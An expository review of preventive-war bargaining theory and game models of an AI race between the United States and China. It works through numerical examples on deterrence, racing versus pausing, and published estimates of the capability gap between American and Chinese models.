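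A declining state's incentive to attack depends on how many percentage points its chance of winning will fall, not on the proportional drop. A weak state has little to gain from a war today, so its rival can satisfy it with a small concession. A near-equal state that expects the balance to tip against it has a good chance of winning now and almost none later. A leader that expects its rival to catch up has nearly the same incentive, since its chance of winning falls by about as much.

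In the slow decline, B must give A about two thirds of what is in dispute today to keep the peace, because A needs at least 0.35 and can count on only 0.28 from the future. If B refused to give this much, it would cause a war that a bargain could have prevented.

If war is destructive enough, A does better by waiting. When war destroys 90 percent of all value, attacking just before parity collapses gives A 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, while waiting can give it 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.10. With the other numbers unchanged, A attacks only if war would destroy less than about 78 percent of all value.

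This turning point depends heavily on who gains from keeping the peace. In Powell's version of preventive war, the declining state makes the offers and keeps what the two save by not fighting. When war destroys 30 percent, this adds δd, or 0.27, to what A can expect from waiting, which is enough to keep A from attacking in any of the four situations. When parity is collapsing, attacking is worth 0.35 and waiting up to 0.40. For the leader, attacking is worth 0.63 and waiting about 0.69. A would attack at the collapse of parity only if war destroyed less than about 26 percent. Fearon's assumption seems closer to what people fear about superintelligence, since the side that has it would presumably set the terms. But a weaker state that still had nuclear weapons might keep some of the gains.

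If the balance of power will shift in B's favor within weeks, B also has little time to make concessions first. Under Powell's assumption, with war destroying 30 percent, A would attack at the collapse of parity if the present period accounted for less than about 2 percent of all value, rather than 10 percent. An intelligence explosion would therefore be dangerous partly because it would leave so little time for concessions.

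Powell applies the same reasoning to bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power. He builds on Fearon's model, in which two states dividing territory never fight if each small concession changes the balance only slightly. The weaker side keeps yielding a little more instead. War becomes certain only when one concession causes a large jump in the other side's chance of winning. Powell puts the necessary jump at d/(1 − d) or more, where d is the fraction of the disputed value that war destroys. If war destroys 30 percent, the jump must be at least 43 percentage points. Powell notes that territory rarely produces such a jump. Advanced AI chips would not either if each shipment made the buyer's AI slightly better, but a shipment that let the buyer start an intelligence explosion might.

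The argument so far treats each state as a single decision-maker. Powell shows that leaders may fight even when their country would do better to settle, if victory would improve their own chances of staying in power. A leader who had promised to win the AI race and was about to lose it might have this motive.

### Acting on a suspicion

A does not have to be certain that the balance will tip. Suppose A thinks parity will collapse with probability q and will otherwise continue. Its expected chance of winning tomorrow is then 0.5 − 0.45q. With δ at 0.9 and d at 0.3, A attacks when

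0.35 > 0.1 + 0.63(0.5 − 0.45q)

The right side equals 0.415 − 0.2835q, so A attacks once its belief q is above 0.229. If war would destroy 60 percent of all value instead of 30, q must be above about 0.49.

If a government attacked whenever it saw a 25 percent chance that its rival was about to pull ahead, and that estimate was accurate, it would be wrong about the rival three times out of four. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Cautious leaders might well reason this way, but in the example A attacks without reliable intelligence because it thinks waiting for proof would be worse than attacking by mistake.

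Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro pointed out in their 2014 article "Known Unknowns" that large, rapid shifts in power usually come from decisions to build weapons, rather than from economic growth that nobody controls. If everyone can observe such a decision, the threat of preventive war should deter it, and peace holds. If a state can build in secret, it may be tempted to present its rivals with a finished weapon. Knowing this, the rivals may attack on ambiguous evidence, and may attack a state that was not building weapons. Debs and Monteiro used the 2003 invasion of Iraq as their example.

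The dangerous half of their argument applies fairly well to AI, because seeing a data center reveals little about the AI inside it. The reassuring half applies less well. It requires a clear act for the threat to deter, but a breakthrough could come from a change in software. A government might not know it was about to cross a rival's red line, and the rival might not have decided where that line was.

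### How prevention turns into preemption

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining power over the coming years, but the possibility of one can make both sides fear an attack within hours. If B suspects that A is considering a strike on B's data centers, B may put its forces on alert or prepare to strike first. A sees these preparations and now has to worry about an attack it did not previously expect.

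The economist Thomas Schelling described the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in The Strategy of Conflict (1960). He imagined a homeowner with a gun who goes downstairs at night and comes face to face with an armed burglar. Both might be happy for the burglar to leave. But each may fire first in self-defense because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or thinks the other expects him to.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the advantage of striking first matters. Suppose peace is worth 0.5 to each side, war destroys 30 percent of the total, and whoever strikes first wins with a probability of 0.6. Striking first is then worth 0.42, and being struck first is worth 0.28. If A thinks that B will strike with probability q, waiting is worth 0.5 − 0.22q, so A will wait unless q is above about 36 percent. If the first striker's chance of winning rises to 0.7, striking first is worth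 0.49 and being struck first is worth 0.21, so A will strike once q is above about 3 percent. Each side knows that the other would also strike at so low a probability, which gives it more reason to expect an attack.

Powell regards preemption as another case of a shift in power. A government that keeps negotiating gives up the chance to strike first and leaves that chance to its rival. The balance of power then moves against the government, even though neither side has acquired a new weapon.

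Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages cause wars on their own. European leaders greatly overestimated the value of attacking first in July 1914, but even they did not conclude that one side must always attack. That conclusion would have been strange, because they had lived in peace with the same military technology until then. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes more dangerous by narrowing the range of deals that both sides will keep. He also notes that Powell, in a 1989 article on nuclear crises, denied that Schelling's spiral of fear could occur between rational adversaries.

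Fearon's point about 1914 is less reassuring for AI because it relies on governments having had time to learn that they could live with the existing technology. AI systems can improve within months, so a government could enter a crisis with one estimate of its rival's cyber capabilities and receive a much higher one before it ended. If a 3 percent change is enough to make attack rational, even a false report might prompt one.

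### Attacking to keep a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash applied this literature to AGI in a RAND working paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, their framework has four variables: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well preventive action would work, what they would lose by taking it, and whether they think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes excessive demands that the rival would make once it is stronger, as well as war.

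The worked example fixes that last variable by assuming that B will use all the power it gets. Governments often assume their friends won't. Britain has no reason to bomb American data centers, however capable American AI becomes, because it doesn't expect the United States to use AI to subjugate it. The argument therefore requires both political hostility and the technology.

Burdette and Demelash analyzed three scenarios for preventive action and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They found that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. They think the risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect these changes to be rapid and the first state's lead to last.

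Differences in knowledge and capability plausibly explain why a monopolist would be more likely to attack than a state trying to prevent a monopoly. The size of the shift in power does not explain it, because in the worked example the leader about to lose its lead and the state about to lose parity have almost the same incentive. A monopolist has seen AGI work, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to guess whether its rival will succeed, and its estimate may be below the 23 percent in the example. The monopolist may also expect its AGI to make an attack easier or more effective, while the other state must use the forces it already has.

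Powell describes another motive for war that might apply to a monopolist. A state that can deter its rival indefinitely may still prefer war, because the cost of deterrence never ends. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the expense of staying far enough ahead of the Soviet Union. He feared that paying it indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship, and he wondered whether his government might then have a duty to start the war at the best moment. The United States did not attack. An AI leader might face a similar continuing expense if it had to keep building data centers and replacing chips to stay ahead.

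These findings suggest that the country that has just won the race may have more reason to attack, and better means, than the country that is losing, which is usually expected to be the attacker. The winner also has more alternatives, since it could use its advantage to grow faster or to negotiate from strength.

Clark concludes that if the risk of an attack depends on leaders believing that AI will be immensely powerful, then convincing them of this makes an attack more likely. He writes that most people would say experts should inform policymakers anyway, but he does not think this settles the matter. Keeping leaders ignorant would also be dangerous, because leaders who learned late would have less time to bargain, and in the worked example a shift that arrives with little warning is harder to settle peacefully.

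Clark notes that slow adoption would lower the risk because a country that had fallen behind could expect to catch up. Burdette and Demelash also recommend dispersing and hardening data centers, which would make a preventive attack harder to carry out and less likely to succeed.

### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons. If war between them would destroy 90 percent of everything they valued, neither would have reason to attack under the worked example's assumptions, even if parity were certain to collapse. Fearon argues in his 2025 chapter in the Kreps and colleagues collection that AI would not cause such a collapse between nuclear powers, because neither a disarming first strike nor a nearly perfect defense is likely to work.

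A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stores at about the same time. If an attacker had 100 targets and an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, it would destroy all of them only about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, at least one target would still survive in about one attempt in ten. Fearon's objection is stronger than this arithmetic suggests, because nobody could know the percentages. The strike would involve thousands of steps that the attacker could not rehearse, so even a superintelligent system would have no reliable basis for estimating them.

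In support, he cites Edward Geist, who argues in Deterrence Under Uncertainty (2023) that combining data from vast numbers of sensors to locate every weapon may be computationally intractable, even for quantum computers.

Hacking may not avoid these difficulties. Fearon points out that it would usually disable a rival's nuclear command system only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. The defender could also isolate its systems more strictly from outside networks and use random codes printed on paper.

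Fearon thinks missile defense is even harder. An opponent could build more missiles that change course unpredictably, surround them with decoys, or use something other than missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it is concerned about American missile defenses. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, a suggestion Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. In the extreme case, a state might smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's territory in advance.

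Fearon concludes that even a state with a huge economic and technological lead could not safely invade a nuclear power. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Despite its advantages, the United States has not even been able to coerce North Korea into giving up its nuclear program. Fearon writes that conflicts between great powers before nuclear weapons were like wrestling matches, decided by size and strength. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win.

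If he is right, nuclear weapons raise d in the worked example by making war today far more destructive. They also limit what A can lose tomorrow, so p′ stays much closer to p when the state's survival is at stake. A country that fell behind in AI might lose influence, markets or marginal territory, but it would keep its independence, and its position would be more like the slow decline.

Other contributors to the same collection answer that leaders may believe otherwise, which is Mueller's general point about AGI. Miles Brundage warns that a government might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it thought its rival was close to neutralizing its deterrent. Fearon's engineering arguments would not reassure leaders who had never heard them or did not trust them.

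But this reply holds only if the government also believes it can strike without provoking nuclear retaliation. A government that fears losing its deterrent next year faces a rival whose own deterrent still works today. If an attack now would bring nuclear retaliation, d is already 0.9, and in the example even certainty about the coming collapse does not justify attacking. Burdette and Demelash likewise say that leaders might gamble on war if they expect an irrevocable shift that leaves them at their enemies' mercy and also think force can prevent it without escalating to a general war.

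Suppose a strike destroys 10 percent of all value if it stays limited and 90 percent if it escalates. Under Fearon's assumption about who gains from peace, A would attack when parity collapsed unless it thought the chance of escalation was above about 85 percent. Under Powell's assumption, that threshold is about 20 percent. The 85 percent figure is hard to take seriously as a prediction, because a government that ran that much risk of nuclear war would have to regard losing the race as nearly as bad as the war itself.

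This result depends mostly on the assumed damage of war, which the example measures as a share of what the two sides are dividing. If they are competing for influence in Asia, a nuclear war would destroy far more than that influence is worth, and no shift in power could make it rational. Preventive war between nuclear powers makes sense only to leaders who think they would lose almost everything if they lost the race, and Fearon's chapter gives them good reasons to doubt that they would.

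Fearon's argument does not cover AI that could manipulate people so effectively that it controlled a rival's generals or leaders. Decoys and submarines would not protect against this. Fearon thinks such a capability is fanciful, and adds that a government that expected it should not want to race for it, because it could not trust even its own leaders with it. That is a fair reply to someone who advocates racing, but it is less of an answer to a government that believes its rival is racing anyway.

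A more practical weakness is that dispersing weapons, laying decoys and building new delivery systems can take years. Fearon accepts that how fast and how well a state responds will depend on its politics and organizations. If AI improved one side's ability to find weapons faster than the other could hide them, retaliation might look less certain for a time. Even then, Fearon doubts that any leader would plan a first strike, because the attacker still could not test it. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Some of the countermeasures would make such a crisis worse. A missile that needs no contact after launch is safe from hacking, but nobody can call it back. A government that discovered a smuggled bomb in one of its cities would wonder how many more there were.

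## Game models of the race

Calculations about preventive war take an expected shift in power as given and don't cover why two countries would cause one by racing. Several researchers have built small games to study the decision to race. The players choose how fast to develop AI and how much risk to accept, and in most of the games they cannot attack each other.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. A team cannot change its capability, but it chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

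A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader chooses safety level s and the runner-up trails by a gap g. The runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − g, which then becomes its chance of success. If it lets the leader win instead, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The runner-up does better by cutting safety whenever s − g > s(1 − e), or equivalently, s > g/e. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to g/e to stop the runner-up from trying to overtake it.

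With two teams, the probability of disaster depends on the gap between them. If the gap is 0.1, the trailing team could cancel the lead by lowering its safety level by 0.1.

| Gap | Disaster if e = 1 | Disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 90% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

In the model, a narrower gap always makes the winner less careful. Halving the enmity helps a great deal when the gap is wide but very little when it is narrow, and if the teams are exactly equal, even mild enmity leads the winner to take no precautions. The model lets a team trade away all its safety for speed at a fixed rate, so its percentages are not forecasts, and the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

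Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can be dangerous. They compared three cases: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. In all three, chance sets each team's capability somewhere between 0 and µ (mu), so a high µ means that ability matters more than risk-taking. For two teams, their formulas give these average probabilities of disaster:

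| | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption that a team does not know its own capability was close to the real situation in AI research, where organizations know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is.

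The averages combine cases in which knowledge has opposite effects. With µ and e both at 1, teams that know nothing always choose a safety level of 0.5, while teams that know everything choose a level equal to the gap. Knowledge therefore makes teams more careful if the gap is above 0.5 and less careful if it is below. The gap exceeds 0.5 in only a quarter of random draws, and never does so between near-equal powers.

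This raises a concern about Sarah Kreps's proposal to let rivals observe AI development, because observation might show two governments that they are equally advanced and push both to take less care over safety. Increasing the number of teams from two to five also raises the average probability of disaster from 67 to 83 percent when µ and e are both 1 and the teams have full knowledge.

### When racing is the better choice whatever the rival does

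In Armstrong and colleagues' model every team is already racing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the RAND Corporation, ask what would make a country speed up in the first place. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline path and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first. The report uses four symbols:

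- A is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which can still benefit from adopting the technology.
- x is the probability that a country on the baseline path comes first when its rival accelerates. It lies between 0 and one half.
- c is the cost that both countries pay if either of them accelerates. It covers misuse of AI, loss of control and instability between great powers.

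If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of coming first. Accelerating is then the better choice, whatever the rival does, if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. The country's chance of coming first rises from one half to 1 − x, and coming first is worth A − B more than coming second. If the rival has already accelerated, joining in brings the same gain and no further loss, because both countries will lose c anyway.

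Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance from 50 to 80 percent, which is worth 0.3 × 80, or 24. If c is 10, the payoffs are as follows, with Country 1's first:

| c = 10 | Country 2 keeps to baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 keeps to baseline** | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, and they end up with 50 each instead of 60. If c is 40, it is above the threshold of 24 and the game changes:

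| c = 40 | Country 2 keeps to baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 keeps to baseline** | 60, 60 | −4, 44 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 44, −4 | 20, 20 |

Now neither country wants to accelerate if the other holds back. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the same structure as the stag hunt. Their payoffs imply that a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival will do the same with a probability above (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c, which here is 24/40, or 60 percent. The threshold would be 96 percent if c were 25 and 10 percent if c were 240. A greater shared danger makes restraint easier because each side needs less trust in the other.

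The two countries are equal by assumption, so how close they are affects the result only through x. When rivals are months apart, accelerating may well decide who comes first, and x will be low. A country with a large lead has less to gain from accelerating. If its chance of coming first were 90 percent at equal speed and accelerating raised it to 95, the gain would be only 4, and the country would hold back even with c at 10, provided its rival did too. The country behind might still race, because if accelerating raised its chance from 10 to 30 percent, the gain would be 16, which is enough to make it do so.

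Governments can also revise their plans as AI develops, so Abraham and colleagues added a version with many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. These returns are C each if both keep to the baseline and D each if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets F and the other gets E. The countries agree to hold back, and if one ever accelerates, both do so from then on. Rearranged, the condition for this arrangement to last is

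c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

The left side is what a country gives up by cheating, and the right side is its one-time gain. Let c be 10 again, and let C, D and F be 5, 3 and 8. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the left side is 28 and the right side is about 7, so restraint lasts. If the chance is 50 percent, the left side is 12 and the right side is 14.5, so restraint fails. With these payoffs, the same two governments would cooperate while AGI seemed distant and race once it seemed close.

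The model keeps the probability of AGI constant. In practice it would presumably rise, which would make cooperation harder. Abraham and colleagues note that cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma breaks down when the players know which round will be last, because nobody can punish cheating in that round, so nobody has a reason to hold back in the round before it. Two governments that agreed on roughly when AGI would become likely would be in a similar position, and might start racing well before that date.

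### Sabotage and wonder weapons

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It models the United States and China, first in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but both countries adopt a policy of sabotage against each other. Under MAIM, sabotage is meant to remain a threat, but in this game both sides carry it out.

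Root then adds three features that each make the competition worse: destabilizing "wonder weapons" that might come from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition helps in Abraham and colleagues' model. A likely explanation is that nobody could punish a country that had won with a wonder weapon.

The prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier illustrate this. Mutual restraint brings each side 3 per round, arming alone brings 4, and arming together brings 2. Suppose each round counts for δ times as much as the one before. A side that cheats by arming gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, so restraint lasts if δ is at least one half. Now suppose cheating also has a 25 percent chance of producing a weapon that leaves the rival helpless, which would give the cheater 4 in every later round. Restraint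 then lasts only if δ is at least two thirds. If the chance of getting the weapon is 50 percent or more, restraint fails no matter how much the players care about the future. Near-equality makes restraint harder to sustain, because each side has a real chance of getting the weapon and knows that the other does too.

Root finds a way out of the race only in the last version of the model, which includes accumulating existential and systemic risks such as misuse, misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and proliferation. These shared risks could make cooperation on nonproliferation worthwhile for both countries.

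### The race as a problem of trust

Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers all sides share should be built into the game. They count war, loss of control and concentration of power among these dangers. In their view, a system that could defeat the armed forces of great powers would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control, and the sudden progress that a decisive advantage requires would leave the least time to develop methods of control. Whoever controlled the system would also have an advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreigners, so an American victory might end American democracy.

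If racing is this dangerous, the game is a stag hunt, which the paper calls a trust dilemma. In its example, each country gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The paper's printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but that would make restraint the best choice whatever the other country did, which contradicts the paper's own definition of a trust dilemma.

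With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. This supports the paper's claim that verification of an agreement could be far from perfect. The paper adds that its analysis would hold even if states only slightly preferred mutual restraint. The game would still be a trust dilemma, but countries would need far more trust in each other. If mutual restraint were worth 2.1 instead of 10, each country would have to be 91 percent sure that the other would hold back.

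The payoff for being left behind matters just as much. Katzke and Futerman assume that states put survival first and regard being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome, yet in their table this outcome is only one point worse than a race. If its payoff were −50, with mutual restraint still at 10, a country would need to be 86 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing the same. They could answer that a race would be nearly as bad as defeat, since it might end in war or loss of control, but their argument then depends on leaders agreeing. A leader who expected to control the superintelligence personally might not see the concentration of power as a harm.

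Katzke and Futerman's example shows how a well-informed state could still choose to race. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as disastrous as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. It therefore chooses to build. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 percent would reverse the decision, even if US leaders cared no more about humanity than before.

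### Self-interest and a moratorium

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to calculate how bad loss of control would have to be for a self-interested state to prefer a pause. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. The model is particularly useful because the gap between the two countries can vary.

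A leader and a laggard each choose to race or to pause. A racing country that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, while a pausing country that wins has no such risk. A safe victory is worth 1, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W = 1, the winner takes everything. Loss of control reduces both countries' payoffs by an amount that can be larger than the value of victory. A fourth variable, σ (sigma), determines how much luck affects the race, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

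Let s be the safety level of a racing country, which is 0.85, and let R be the rival's chance of winning if both pause. A country will pause alongside a pausing rival if the cost of losing control is at least

[W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−(1 − s)/σ)] × R − 1

It will pause even if the rival races if the cost is at least

[sW/(1 − s)] × [exp((1 − s)/σ) − 1] × R − 1

With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, which is the paper's case of well-informed enemies, these thresholds are about 5.18R − 1 and 19.73R − 1. The results for three sizes of gap follow, where the ranges are costs of losing control, measured against a safe victory worth 1:

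| Gap | Leader's chance if both pause | Both race | Both racing or both pausing can last | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | never | above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 73% | below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | never | above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | 88% | below 1.35 | never | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |

Roussel and colleagues call the case in which both countries must race "Preemption", by which they mean racing first, not a military attack. They write that this case dominates near parity, but in their formulas the range of costs that forces both countries to race is wider at a gap of 0.1 than at zero.

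An example with a cost of 2 shows why. Winning by racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 2, or 0.55. At exact parity, a country has a 50 percent chance of winning with no risk if both pause. Racing would raise its chance of winning to 82 percent, but that is worth only 0.82 × 0.55, or 0.45, which is less than 0.50, so it pauses. At a gap of 0.1, the laggard has a 27 percent chance if both pause. Racing would raise this to 62 percent, which is worth 0.34, more than the 0.27 from pausing. The laggard races because it has less to lose, and the leader then races too.

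Parity has a different disadvantage. Two equal countries can get stuck in a race even when the cost is as high as 8.8, because neither will stop alone. A country far enough ahead would stop by itself even if the cost were much lower. In this model, equal countries can still avoid a race, but whether they do depends on trust across a far wider range of beliefs about the danger.

Less hostility also makes a pause easier to agree on. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the minimum cost at which equal powers can agree to pause falls from 1.59 to 0.81. More luck in the race has a similar effect, because it makes the reward for cutting corners less certain. With σ at 0.2 and W at 1, the minimum cost is 0.76.

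The model's main weakness is that "pausing" does not stop anyone from building superintelligence. When both countries pause, one of them still wins, with perfect safety, so the outcome resembles a careful race more than a moratorium. If W is 1, the loser still gets nothing and would have the motive for preventive attack that a real moratorium should remove. The assumption that pausing eliminates all risk is also optimistic.

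Roussel and colleagues think losing control of AI is seen as increasingly harmful. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, opinion polls in the United States, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. This is good evidence that more people are worried, but much weaker evidence about how leaders would compare loss of control with defeat by a rival, which is the quantity used in the formulas.

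### Why the models disagree

The models share most of their logic, and the gloomy and hopeful results differ largely because of a few payoffs. One difference is whether losing control counts as worse than losing the race. Armstrong and colleagues give a disaster a value of 0, and a rival's success can also be worth 0. When both are 0, the harm from losing control is zero on Roussel and colleagues' scale, and near-equal powers will always race if W is 1.

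Katzke and Futerman's example also treats domination by China and loss of control as equally bad. They mention that the physicist Arthur Compton, considering whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. A government that agreed with him would consider loss of control much worse than domination and would probably hold back.

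The models also differ on whether one country can reduce the danger by itself. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the present situation a "suicide region", in which both governments know that AGI is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. It argues that a rational government will ignore the risk, because everyone shares it while only the winner gets the prize. This argument holds only if the risk would be about the same whether or not that government raced.

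Abraham and colleagues make nearly the same assumption. In their game both countries lose c whenever either accelerates, even if the careful country wins, so no value of c, however high, makes a country hold back against a rival that accelerates. Suppose instead that they lose c only if an accelerating country comes first. With the earlier numbers, a country facing an accelerating rival gets 36 − 0.8c if it holds back and 60 − c if it accelerates, so holding back is better if c is above 120. This change produces the result that Roussel and colleagues find at high costs, where a country will stop even if its rival does not.

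Both assumptions are partly right. The danger of an uncontrolled AI depends a good deal on how careful its builder is, so it matters who wins. But in Abraham and colleagues' report, c also includes instability between great powers, which a race could cause no matter who won. A reckless country that came second might still build its own unsafe system, and Roussel and colleagues note that their model leaves this possibility out.

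### From beliefs to behavior

Of these models, only Root's includes a preemptive strike among its moves. Katzke and Futerman count war among the harms of racing but don't model the decision to start one. Abraham and colleagues' payoffs show where that decision could arise. With c at 10, a race in which both countries accelerate has an expected payoff of 50 for each, the average of 90 for the winner and 10 for the loser. A country that discovered it was losing could expect only 10. An attack that restored an even chance of winning would bring that back to 50, before subtracting any losses from fighting and retaliation. The country would therefore have reason to attack if it expected those losses to be less than 40, even if entering the race had been sensible for both countries.

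Most of the models also keep the gap fixed, but IAPS points out that an intelligence explosion could widen it quickly. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a wider gap makes the leader more careful, so a country that expected to pull away might plan to cut corners on safety at first and become careful later. Its rival would have the same plan, and both would be least careful when the gap was smallest.

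Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards. If Country 1 instead thinks c is 40 while Country 2 thinks it is 10, and each knows what the other believes, Country 2 will accelerate whatever Country 1 does. Country 1 would prefer mutual restraint, but it expects Country 2 to accelerate, so it accelerates too. Persuading only one government that AI is dangerous would therefore not prevent a race.

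The games suggest a way to infer something about these beliefs from governments' behavior. A government that thought c was above the threshold should accept restraint if it could verify that its rival was holding back. One that claimed to think so but still refused would probably consider the danger smaller than it said, or value winning more.

The games don't give the probability that leaders hold any of these beliefs, or that the beliefs are correct. Roussel and colleagues based their 15 percent risk on surveys that asked AI researchers to guess, and the median guess for human extinction in such surveys is often nearer 5 percent. If racing carried a 5 percent risk, and cutting corners brought a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, equal powers could agree on a pause only if the harm from losing control were at least 2.93, compared with 1.59 at 15 percent.

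## How close the two powers are, and whether superintelligence could be detected

Most of the game models fix the gap between the two countries in advance. In 2026, published estimates put Chinese AI anywhere from a couple of weeks to nine months behind American AI. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, and only some of those things are relevant to whether either country has an advantage it could use.

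### Four measurements of the gap

Four organizations publish figures along with their methods. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI models' answers. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), a study by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking.

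| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Users' votes on the best American and Chinese models, March 2026 | 2.7% |
| Epoch AI | Index scores of the best American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and publicly released American models in five fields, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | Two downloadable models and the best closed ones, hacking only, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |

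Stanford's 2.7 percent is the gap between Arena ratings of 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic, and 1,464 for the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. Arena's ratings, like the chess ratings they are modeled on, have no natural zero, so a percentage gap means little. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent without changing Arena's predictions. By the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. That is close, but most people on such a site ask for everyday help, and two models can write equally good emails even if only one of them can break into a network. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that a high place on Arena partly reflects adaptation to the site.

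The gap is easier to interpret as a lag in months. On average, Epoch AI finds, the best Chinese model scores what the best American one scored seven months earlier. Kimi K2 Thinking, a leading Chinese model from November 2025, scored 145.1 on the index, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from the same month, scored 154.0. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so this 8.9-point difference equals between seven and eight months of progress. The uncertainty is large, since Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2 Thinking alone, 142.8 to 147.0, spans more than three months of progress.

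CAISI borrowed its method from school testing. It treats each AI model as a student with an ability θ (theta) and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ (delta). The student's chance of answering correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. If DeepSeek's model would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

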